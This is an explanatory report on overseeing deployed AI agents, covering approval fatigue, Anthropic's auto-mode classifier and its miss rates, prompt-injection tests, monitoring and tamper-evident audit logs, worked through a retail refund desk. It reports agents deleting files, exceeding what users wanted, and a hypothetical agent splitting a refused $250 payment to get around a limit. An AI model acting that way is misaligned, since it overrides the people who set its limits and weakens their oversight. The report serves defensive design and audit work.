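Agents also cause damage when nobody is trying to mislead them. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security vendor Cyera, count 188 cases in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an attacker's involvement. They began with 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press, safety research and online forums. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases, including the 188.

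The count is inexact. The article's three categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. Those cases include robotaxis that stranded passengers. The article's examples include a customer-service database that was open to the public, which is an ordinary access-settings fault, and several complaints from individual users on GitHub. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of loss.

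Deletion is the largest group, with 65 cases, mostly involving coding agents that could act without confirmation. YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, from a research project on how agents misuse file systems, provides some support from outside the security industry. Its 290 public reports include 158 confirmed incidents and 49 attack demonstrations. The two collections may overlap, and neither shows how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many runs went well. But they show that damage without an attacker is common enough for a security team to plan for.

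### What OWASP and NIST ask for

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025). The list extends least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, to what OWASP calls "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains that an agent should also get only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. For example, a refund agent that works from a fixed list of claims needs less freedom than one that may search for customers to compensate.

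According to Descope, which sells identity software, OWASP recommends countering tool misuse with temporary credentials that expire straight after use. To counter the abuse of identity and privilege, OWASP recommends a separate identity for each agent and a narrow, short-lived token for each task. Descope overstates the case when it concludes that all of OWASP's advice leads to identity, because a properly identified agent can still use its permissions to refund the wrong claim.

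The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that security concerns hold back adoption and that existing security practices need adapting. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) finds recurring requests for agent identities with limited credentials, least privilege, and monitoring that can undo changes. Respondents also asked for a "deterministic enforcement/policy layer", meaning ordinary code that applies the rules the same way every time, as the payment system does with the $200 ceiling.

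A separate NIST project concerns identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards to agents, including OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. The paper sets no requirements. It asks how a company can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and what limits the damage once a prompt injection has succeeded. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave untrusted agents from outside for later.

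The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August 2026, NIST still listed its sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. A supplier that advertises an agent as "NIST-compliant" should therefore be able to name the publication it means, which is probably one of NIST's general security standards.

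### How far practice falls short

Many companies limit what their agents may do without giving each one its own identity. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* found that about two-thirds of enterprises enforced agents' permissions while the agents ran, yet nearly two-thirds of agent fleets used shared credentials. If the figures describe the same companies, at least three in ten do both. At such a company, the payment system can check that a shared account may issue refunds, but it can't identify which agent used the account.

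*69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) gives a similar figure: 32% of organisations give every agent a separate, limited identity. It appears to describe VentureBeat's June survey of 107 organisations, so small differences between the reports mean little.

VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports that 65% of companies enforced permissions and 18% isolated their high-risk agents, but only 8% did both. So only about one in eight of the companies that enforced permissions also had isolation to limit the damage if those permissions were too broad.

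Security staff may not know that permissions are too broad. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA, 94% were confident that their agents did not have excessive access, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access (TechFinitive, *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*). The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never. In a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, and a third did not know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, according to Security Point Break (2026).

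Old projects add to the problem. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, which covers the EMA study, reports that companies had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. Many had not fully cleaned up pilots with access to live systems, and about 47% couldn't reliably list all their agents. A retailer that abandons a refund pilot should cancel the agent's credentials the same day and check that they no longer work.

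Slow approval is one reason for these gaps. For its report, AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some still applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. According to Markovic's summary, some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. AWS benefits from faster approval because it sells the cloud services on which many agents run, but the problem is easy to recognise. Engineers who must wait a month for a new agent account will be tempted to use a shared key that is available today.

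## Human approval and monitoring once the agent is live

Suppose a clerk must approve every refund above $50, and the agent proposes about 200 of these a day. After a month, the clerk has approved all 6,000. The approval log would look the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the clerk stopped reading. An approval is evidence only if the clerk could see what was wrong with a bad refund, had time to look, and would have refused it. Otherwise it records little more than who clicked. Plumb reports that more respondents expected to keep human review in VentureBeat's August survey than in July's, but a company can't tell from having a reviewer whether its approvals meet these conditions.

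### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most data on how people supervise agents. The company analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience. Counting a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

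Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, saying such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits."

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this view than it looks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions probably prevented damage, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many. People who distrust the tool may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

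Anthropic also studied 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' own agents, and had Claude classify each one. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound because staff who checked the classifications found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved. Human involvement was lower on harder work, at 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

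These figures cover one supplier's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic saw each call in isolation, so it could have missed a review that happened later, and it couldn't always tell real work from a test. The 0.8% is also an average over many harmless calls, such as reading a file, whereas at the refund desk one of the three calls in a typical run pays out money.

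### Letting a classifier approve actions

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives this as a reason for replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar prompts stop paying attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the AI search company Perplexity calls approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

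A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an approval rate of 97%. Neither number proves carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were for safe commands. Users' settings are better evidence, since about 62% had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do read some requests, though people may reject a plan because they wanted something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

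Auto mode handles an action as follows.

1. Ordinary rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. For other actions, an AI model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.
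4. If it still blocks the action, the software returns the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

The model that makes these decisions, called a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the results of those calls, which could contain a prompt injection, and the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but untrue.

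The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for these real cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

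A retailer can't assume it would get the same rates, because this classifier screens for destructive or unrequested actions, and a wrong refund looks much like a right one. All automated monitors miss some harmful actions, so the limits on the agent's payouts have to stay in place.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans and published a controlled study to support the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the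 testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only auto mode | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Testers blocked 13.6% of commands overall, while auto mode blocked 89%. Using both would have blocked only six more commands than auto mode alone, 943 instead of 937. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

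The testers probably did worse in the study than they would at work, because they had no data of their own at risk and could reasonably have assumed that a paid study would not let them destroy anything important. The comparison also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests.

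Its data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather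 keep an agent away from any data or tools that could do harm. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes his earlier objection that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature", so people can't rely on them as they would on a fixed rule.

The 720 attempts also tested the models more than the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, with attacks succeeding 0.09% of the time on average. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

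People did much better in a study with no company behind it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Some of the actions they allowed were hardly dangerous. For example, 30 of 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

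The participants saw only 18 prompts, each with a plain description, and more than a third were for actions they should refuse. The professional testers saw a single bad command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. A clerk who sees one wrong payment in a hundred is closer to the testers' situation, so a retailer should expect a catch rate well below 60% until it has measured its own.

### Where the gate belongs and what to show there

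The approval gate should come immediately before the payment. By then the agent has found the order and the refund rules, so the clerk has what they need to decide, and the money has not yet been sent.

Not every payment needs to stop there. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first refuse forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. At the refund desk, the payment system would refuse anything above $200 or a second refund on the same order, and allow refunds of up to $50 to the original card. The other 200 or so requests a day would go to the clerk. The clerk should also be able to correct a payment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's cloud business offers an approval gate that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs.

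The retailer should write these rules itself. In Yan's study, some participants set rules in advance for whether the assistant could spend, send, delete or read private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Participants who had to approve every action approved only 40% of those same actions.

Human approval depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for approval to send it. The recipient is correct and the file's name is harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this step has no reason to object. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what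 the volunteers saw.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

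Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence added a gain so small that it could be due to chance. A clearer display can even make reviewers overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), reviewers who used a new display found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

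Prompts in real products often show much less than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), from the research project that compiled 290 public reports of file damage, finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

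A refund clerk needs to see the customer's message and any photograph, the rule that applies, the exact amount and card, and the customer's earlier refunds. A $120 claim for a broken lamp may look different if the customer reported four other breakages that month. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone, here whether the retailer can still cancel the payment. The facts should come from the retailer's own records, because a clerk who reads only the agent's summary will repeat the agent's mistakes. If the amount or card changes after the clerk approves the refund, the software should require a new approval. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 payments a day takes a clerk just under two hours.

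### Testing the people who approve

Asking people whether they check an agent's work carefully is a poor way to tell whether they will catch its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The programmers caught 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the fault and 5.8 when they missed it.

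The retailer can directly measure how well its clerks catch errors by planting wrong payments among those they review, just as it would plant faulty drafts to test a copilot's users. Clerks should know that this happens but not which payments are planted. In its framework, IMDA also asks for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Planted errors should be rare, because clerks who find one every few minutes will be more alert than they would be in their real work. Planting one a day among 200 payments gives 60 in two months. If clerks catch 48 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 68% and 88%.

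If two of the 200 payments are wrong each day, clerks who catch 80% of errors stop about 11 of the 14 wrong payments each week. Clerks who do no better than Anthropic's testers stop two, and the approval gate mainly adds delay.

The retailer should compare the share of errors that reviewers catch early and late in a shift, since fatigue may call for shorter review periods instead of better training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly is a poor choice of approver.

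Telling clerks what they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of the increase.

### Checking a sample of live claims

The gate doesn't cover the small refunds the software pays without approval or the claims the agent refuses, so someone has to check those afterwards. If a clerk needs 30 seconds per decision, checking all 2,000 takes 16.7 hours a day, while checking a random sample of 100 takes 50 minutes.

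Suppose 0.5% of the agent's decisions are wrong, which is 10 a day. The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

After seven days, the clerk has checked 700 decisions, and the chance of finding at least one error rises to 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. These figures hold only if the clerk recognises every error. If the clerk recognises 80% of them, the chances fall to 33% after one day and 94% after seven.

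A sample is therefore a good way to learn within a week that something is wrong, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the clerk finds three errors in 700 decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.25%.

Leaving the other 1,900 decisions unchecked can also cost less than checking them. If a wrong decision costs the retailer $30 on average, 10 a day cost $300. Paying a clerk $20 an hour to check every decision costs $333 a day, so the retailer would lose money even if the clerk caught every error. Actions where a single mistake can cost thousands should go through the approval gate.

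A weekly sample is too slow to catch a sudden fault, but software can continuously monitor the total paid, the share of claims paid, the number of refused payments, and complaints. The threshold for an alert has to suit the period it covers. If the agent normally pays 80% of claims, a shift of three percentage points over a day would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 days. Over one hour, with about 83 claims, a shift that large would happen by chance about half the time. An hourly alert set at three points would go off all day, and staff would learn to ignore it, just as users ignore permission prompts. An hourly alert set at 15 points would give a false alarm every month or two. Sales and holidays add further variation, so the retailer should test its thresholds on past months first.

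### Widening, freezing and withdrawing autonomy

Before it sees the results, the retailer should decide which results would change the agent's permissions, as it did for the tests before release. The rules below assume that the retailer tolerates one wrong decision in 1,000.

| Change | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | 3,000 proposed refunds of $50 to $75 with no error found, by clerks who catch at least 80% of planted errors | The limit for payment without approval rises from $50 to $75, for a small random share of claims at first |
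| Freeze | Three wrong decisions in a week's sample of 700, a catch rate below 80%, or an alert that nobody can explain | Nobody may add permissions or tools, and the daily sample rises from 100 to 300 |
| Withdraw | A payment that breaks a fixed limit, three more wrong decisions in the next 900 sampled, or an urgent alert that nobody answers within 15 minutes | The software stops the agent and cancels its credentials, and clerks take over the claims |

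The rule for widening relies on the larger refunds that clerks have already reviewed, because a clean record on $20 refunds is weak evidence about $70 ones. If half of the payments at the gate fall between $50 and $75, the retailer will have 3,000 reviewed refunds in that range after 30 days. If clerks catch 80% of errors, 3,000 approvals without a correction support an error rate below about 1 in 800, but if clerks approve everything, those approvals provide no evidence about the error rate.

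An agent at the tolerated error rate would trigger the weekly freeze about 3% of the time. An agent that gets 0.5% of decisions wrong would trigger it 68% of the time in a given week and 90% of the time within two weeks. Once the sample rises to 300 a day, sampling the next 900 decisions takes three days. The agent with the 0.5% error rate would then fail 83% of the time, and the one at the tolerated rate about 6%. Some good agents will lose their permissions under these rules, but the clerks can handle claims while somebody investigates.

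Each shift needs one named person, and a deputy, who is allowed to stop the agent without asking anyone. That person should not be responsible for how many claims the desk closes. Restarting the agent should require a second person's agreement, since whoever stopped it will be under pressure to clear the queue. If nobody responds to an urgent alert at 3 a.m., the software has to stop the agent automatically. Fifteen minutes of paying every claim at the $200 ceiling would cost about $4,200, and the retailer can use that figure to decide whether 15 minutes is too long.

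## Keeping records that an auditor can use

In March, an auditor picks out a $120 refund that the retailer's agent paid for a broken lamp the previous November. An engineer opens the trace and finds that the agent's call to the payment tool succeeded after 0.8 seconds, which rules out a technical fault. But the trace doesn't show whether anyone approved the payment beforehand, which refund rules applied that day, or whether anyone has edited the trace since, all of which the auditor needs to know.

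Engineers keep traces to find faults, and several practices that suit this purpose make traces useless to an auditor. Storing one run in ten is enough to spot a slow tool, but it leaves a 90% chance that the run behind a disputed refund wasn't stored. Deleting traces after 30 days saves money, and leaving out the inputs to tool calls keeps customers' details out of the log, but both remove evidence an auditor may need. The engineers who maintain the agent can often edit or delete its traces, which gives them control over the evidence about their own work.

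### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives what a record needs from the verdict an auditor has to reach. That verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on one condition, and if a system fails any of these conditions, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

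| Condition | What the auditor asks | How the refund desk could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are recoverable | What happened? | The log shows a refund but not the amount or the card |
| The record covers the whole run | In what context? | The log shows the payment but not the two attempts that the software refused first |
| Policy is checkable | Did it comply? | Nobody can tell which version of the refund rules applied |
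| Responsibility is attributable | Who was responsible? | The log names an account that several agents share |
| The record is protected | Can I trust the evidence? | An engineer can change an entry without leaving a sign |

Auditors also need records of refused attempts, which are easy to overlook. If an agent is refused a $250 payment and then makes two $125 payments, each successful payment looks normal. Only the refused attempt shows that the agent may have been working around the limit. Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

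They propose measures for each condition. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, and another is the share of necessary details that survive for each recorded action. A log that lists every payment without its amount scores 100% on the first and badly on the second. For policy, the main measure is

policy decidability rate = rules the record can settle ÷ all rules

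If the retailer has 20 rules and three depend on approvals that the log omits, it scores 85%. The three rules it cannot check may govern the largest payments, so the retailer should also list them. A system counts as auditable if it meets the deployer's minimum for each measure. Nian and colleagues don't say what those minimums should be.

People disagree about how much of the model's reasoning to record. Beheshti and colleagues want audit logs to cover everything from reasoning to action. Nian and colleagues focus on actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals. The narrower record is better for auditing refunds, because whether a payment broke a rule depends on what the agent did. The model's reasoning can still help an engineer understand a mistake.

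### A record of one refund

Suppose the retailer has raised its limit from $50 to $100 for payments that don't need approval. A usable record of the lamp refund would look like this.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer 20718, claim 88417, sent through the web form | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 3.2; model version of 1 October 2026 | Whether a later model change explains a different decision |
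| Instruction | Instruction text 14; customer's message, kept in a separate store | What the retailer and the customer asked for |
| Data read | Order 55102 (lamp, $120); damage policy; two earlier refunds | What the agent knew when it decided |
| Tool call with its inputs | Pay refund: order 55102, $120.00, original card | What the agent asked the payment system to do |
| Rule version | Refund rules, version 8 | Which limits applied |
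| Approval | Clerk 17 approved this order, amount and card at 14:31:52 | Whether somebody approved the payment first |
| Result | Paid, reference P-77140 | Whether the money moved |
| Time | Requested at 14:31:05, paid at 14:31:54, 12 November 2026 | The order of events |
| Hash of the previous record | 9f3c…a71e | Whether anyone has since changed or removed an earlier record |

The rule version matters most when the rules have changed. An $80 refund without approval broke the rules under version 7 but complied under version 8, so the retailer has to keep the text of both versions.

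The software would write several linked entries during the run. It should record the payment request before sending it and the result afterwards. If the system crashes in between, the log will contain a payment request with no result, which somebody can look up.

Now suppose the log contains everything except approvals, and the auditor wants to check the rule "refunds above $100 need prior approval".

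| What the log contains about the $120 refund | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approval at 14:31:52, payment at 14:31:54 | The refund complied |
| Payment at 14:31:54, approval at 14:40:10 | The refund broke the rule |
| Payment at 14:31:54, and an entry confirming that nobody had approved it | The refund broke the rule |
| Payment at 14:31:54, and nothing about approval | Nobody can tell |

In the last case, the clerk may have approved the refund without the software recording it, or the agent may have paid without asking. The log would look the same either way, and more entries about payments would not show which happened.

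Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this for rules that software can check mechanically. If such a rule requires a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, the result is undecidable rather than "comply" or "violate". They call this "not a deep result", but it means that whoever designs the log decides, often without realising it, which rules anyone can check later. The proposition is slightly stricter than an auditor needs to be, since the amount alone shows that a $45 refund did not need approval, even if the approval field is missing.

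The retailer can close this gap by making the approval field compulsory and allowing "not required" as an entry, so that a blank field points to a logging fault. Better still, the payment system can refuse any refund above $100 that lacks a valid approval reference and store the reference with the payment, which both enforces the rule and produces the evidence.

Software can check whether an approval came before a payment, but not whether a photograph shows a broken lamp or whether a reply promised too much. Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on such questions as an open problem. The retailer has to keep the photograph and the reply so that a person can judge them.

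### Protecting the record from changes

Even a complete record is weak evidence if the people it could embarrass can edit it. The usual protection begins with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If an employee changes the lamp refund from $120 to $12, the altered record's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break. But an employee who controls the whole log can also recalculate every later fingerprint, producing a new chain that looks intact.

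A digital signature makes this harder. The software signs each record, or each batch, with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The employee who edits the log then also needs the secret key, so the retailer should keep it where the people who run the agent cannot use it.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels.

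| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | Somebody who gets around the storage settings can alter an entry without breaking any link |
| 2 | Hash chain | Somebody who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3 | Signatures that an outsider can check | Somebody with the key can sign a false record |

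Even at level 3, someone could delete the most recent records, because no later record refers to them. The retailer can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening. The fingerprint is 64 characters long with a common method, and it contains no readable customer data. If the retailer's log no longer produces the same fingerprint for that date, somebody has changed or removed a record.

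Protection against tampering has to start when the software writes the record. Signing November's log in March proves only that nobody has changed it since March. A signature also doesn't make a record true. If the software wrongly records that a clerk approved a refund, the entry will still pass the signature check, so an auditor should compare a sample of the agent's records with the bank's.

### What the evidence for these proposals shows

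Nian and colleagues support their case with three experiments, all using tools from their own group. In the first, they scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever input the model sends. They argue that a project with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

This is plausible, but the scan measured security, not auditability. A project can have an unsafe tool and still log every call to it. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions. The six projects also include research software that was not built to withstand an audit, such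 as a simulation of characters in a small town.

The second experiment is more useful to a deployer. It tested Aegis, a checkpoint between the model and its tools that allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and more than 23.1 milliseconds in only 1% of cases, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. A refund with three tool calls would typically take about 25 milliseconds longer, which no customer would notice.

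Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Other deployers are more likely to see the same speed than the same attack result, because the researchers chose the attacks. With only 48 attacks tested, Aegis could still miss up to about 6% of new attacks of exactly the same kind, and real attackers adapt. If the false-alarm rate held at the refund desk, 6,000 tool calls a day would produce 72 false alarms, which would take a clerk about 40 minutes to review at 33 seconds each.

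In the third experiment, the group tried to establish responsibility without logs. Its software hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote each passage. It correctly attributed 82–87% of the text across the main settings. When the testers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to 22–24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Such a tool might help in a dispute over a report that several agents wrote, but it cannot show whether anyone approved a refund.

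Nian and colleagues have not yet run a complete audit on a deployed system, and they tested no commercial products, so their framework is a well-argued checklist whose parts look practical separately. One part is the Auditability Card, a short disclosure form that a supplier could attach to an agent. The supplier states which actions the system records, which stages of a run it covers, which policies software can check, how far back it can trace responsibility, what protects the record, and what happens when logs are missing. According to their sample card for Aegis, the system records only part of the chain when one agent delegates to another, and it cannot recover missing logs.

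A supplier fills in the card itself, so a buyer should test the answers. The retailer could choose 20 refund requests at random, including some that were refused and some that needed approval, and give the records to somebody who has never worked on the agent. That person should be able to tell from the records alone what happened, whether it complied and who was responsible. If they have to ask an engineer a question, a field is missing, and the retailer can add it before a real audit.

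The advice to design records in from the start has support beyond this group. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and academics, produced a list of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The list includes auditability under design and development, with least privilege and traceable identity, rather than under operation and monitoring. These principles don't show that a particular log will pass an audit, but the timing makes sense because nobody can go back months later and add approvals to the log.

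### What OpenTelemetry standardises

A retailer whose agent, model and payment system come from different suppliers may have three logs with different names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the traces and measurements that software produces. It divides a trace into spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Its conventions for AI systems set standard names for these operations and their details.

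OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover creating and running an agent, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover model and tool calls. Together, they leave out several items in the refund record above.

| Part of the refund record | Place in the conventions | Whether software should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name and version | Yes | Yes, when available |
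| Model that actually answered | Yes | Recommended |
| Instructions and messages | Yes | Only if the deployer opts in |
| Name of the tool | Yes | Recommended |
| Inputs and result of the tool call | Yes | Only if the deployer opts in |
| User, rule version and approval | No dedicated field in the agent and tool spans | The deployer has to add them |

With the default settings, the retailer would know that the agent called the payment tool but not how much it paid or to which card. This is the same kind of trace that did not give the auditor enough information in March. The default is still reasonable for a general standard because messages and tool inputs often contain personal data. OpenTelemetry also warns of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can see which data.

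The conventions offer three options: record no content, put the content in the trace, or store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. They suggest the second mainly for systems not yet in production, and the third for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. The third suits an audit best, but the conventions still list a common format for the references as a to-do. Until there is one, each deployer has to invent its own and explain it to the auditor.

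The conventions also allow sampling, in which software keeps only some traces. The retailer should exempt refunds from sampling or keep refund audit records in a separate system that stores every one.

All of these conventions have the status "Development", so names and requirements can change. The project has moved them to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. A deployer can adopt the conventions now but should note which version each record follows. A supplier that advertises "OpenTelemetry support" has promised a common vocabulary, but the buyer still has to ask which optional fields the supplier fills in.

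### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will make keeping logs a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must build them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

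These duties are much less specific than the sample refund record. Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and it does not require hash chains or signatures. A provider could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to prove that a particular approval took place.

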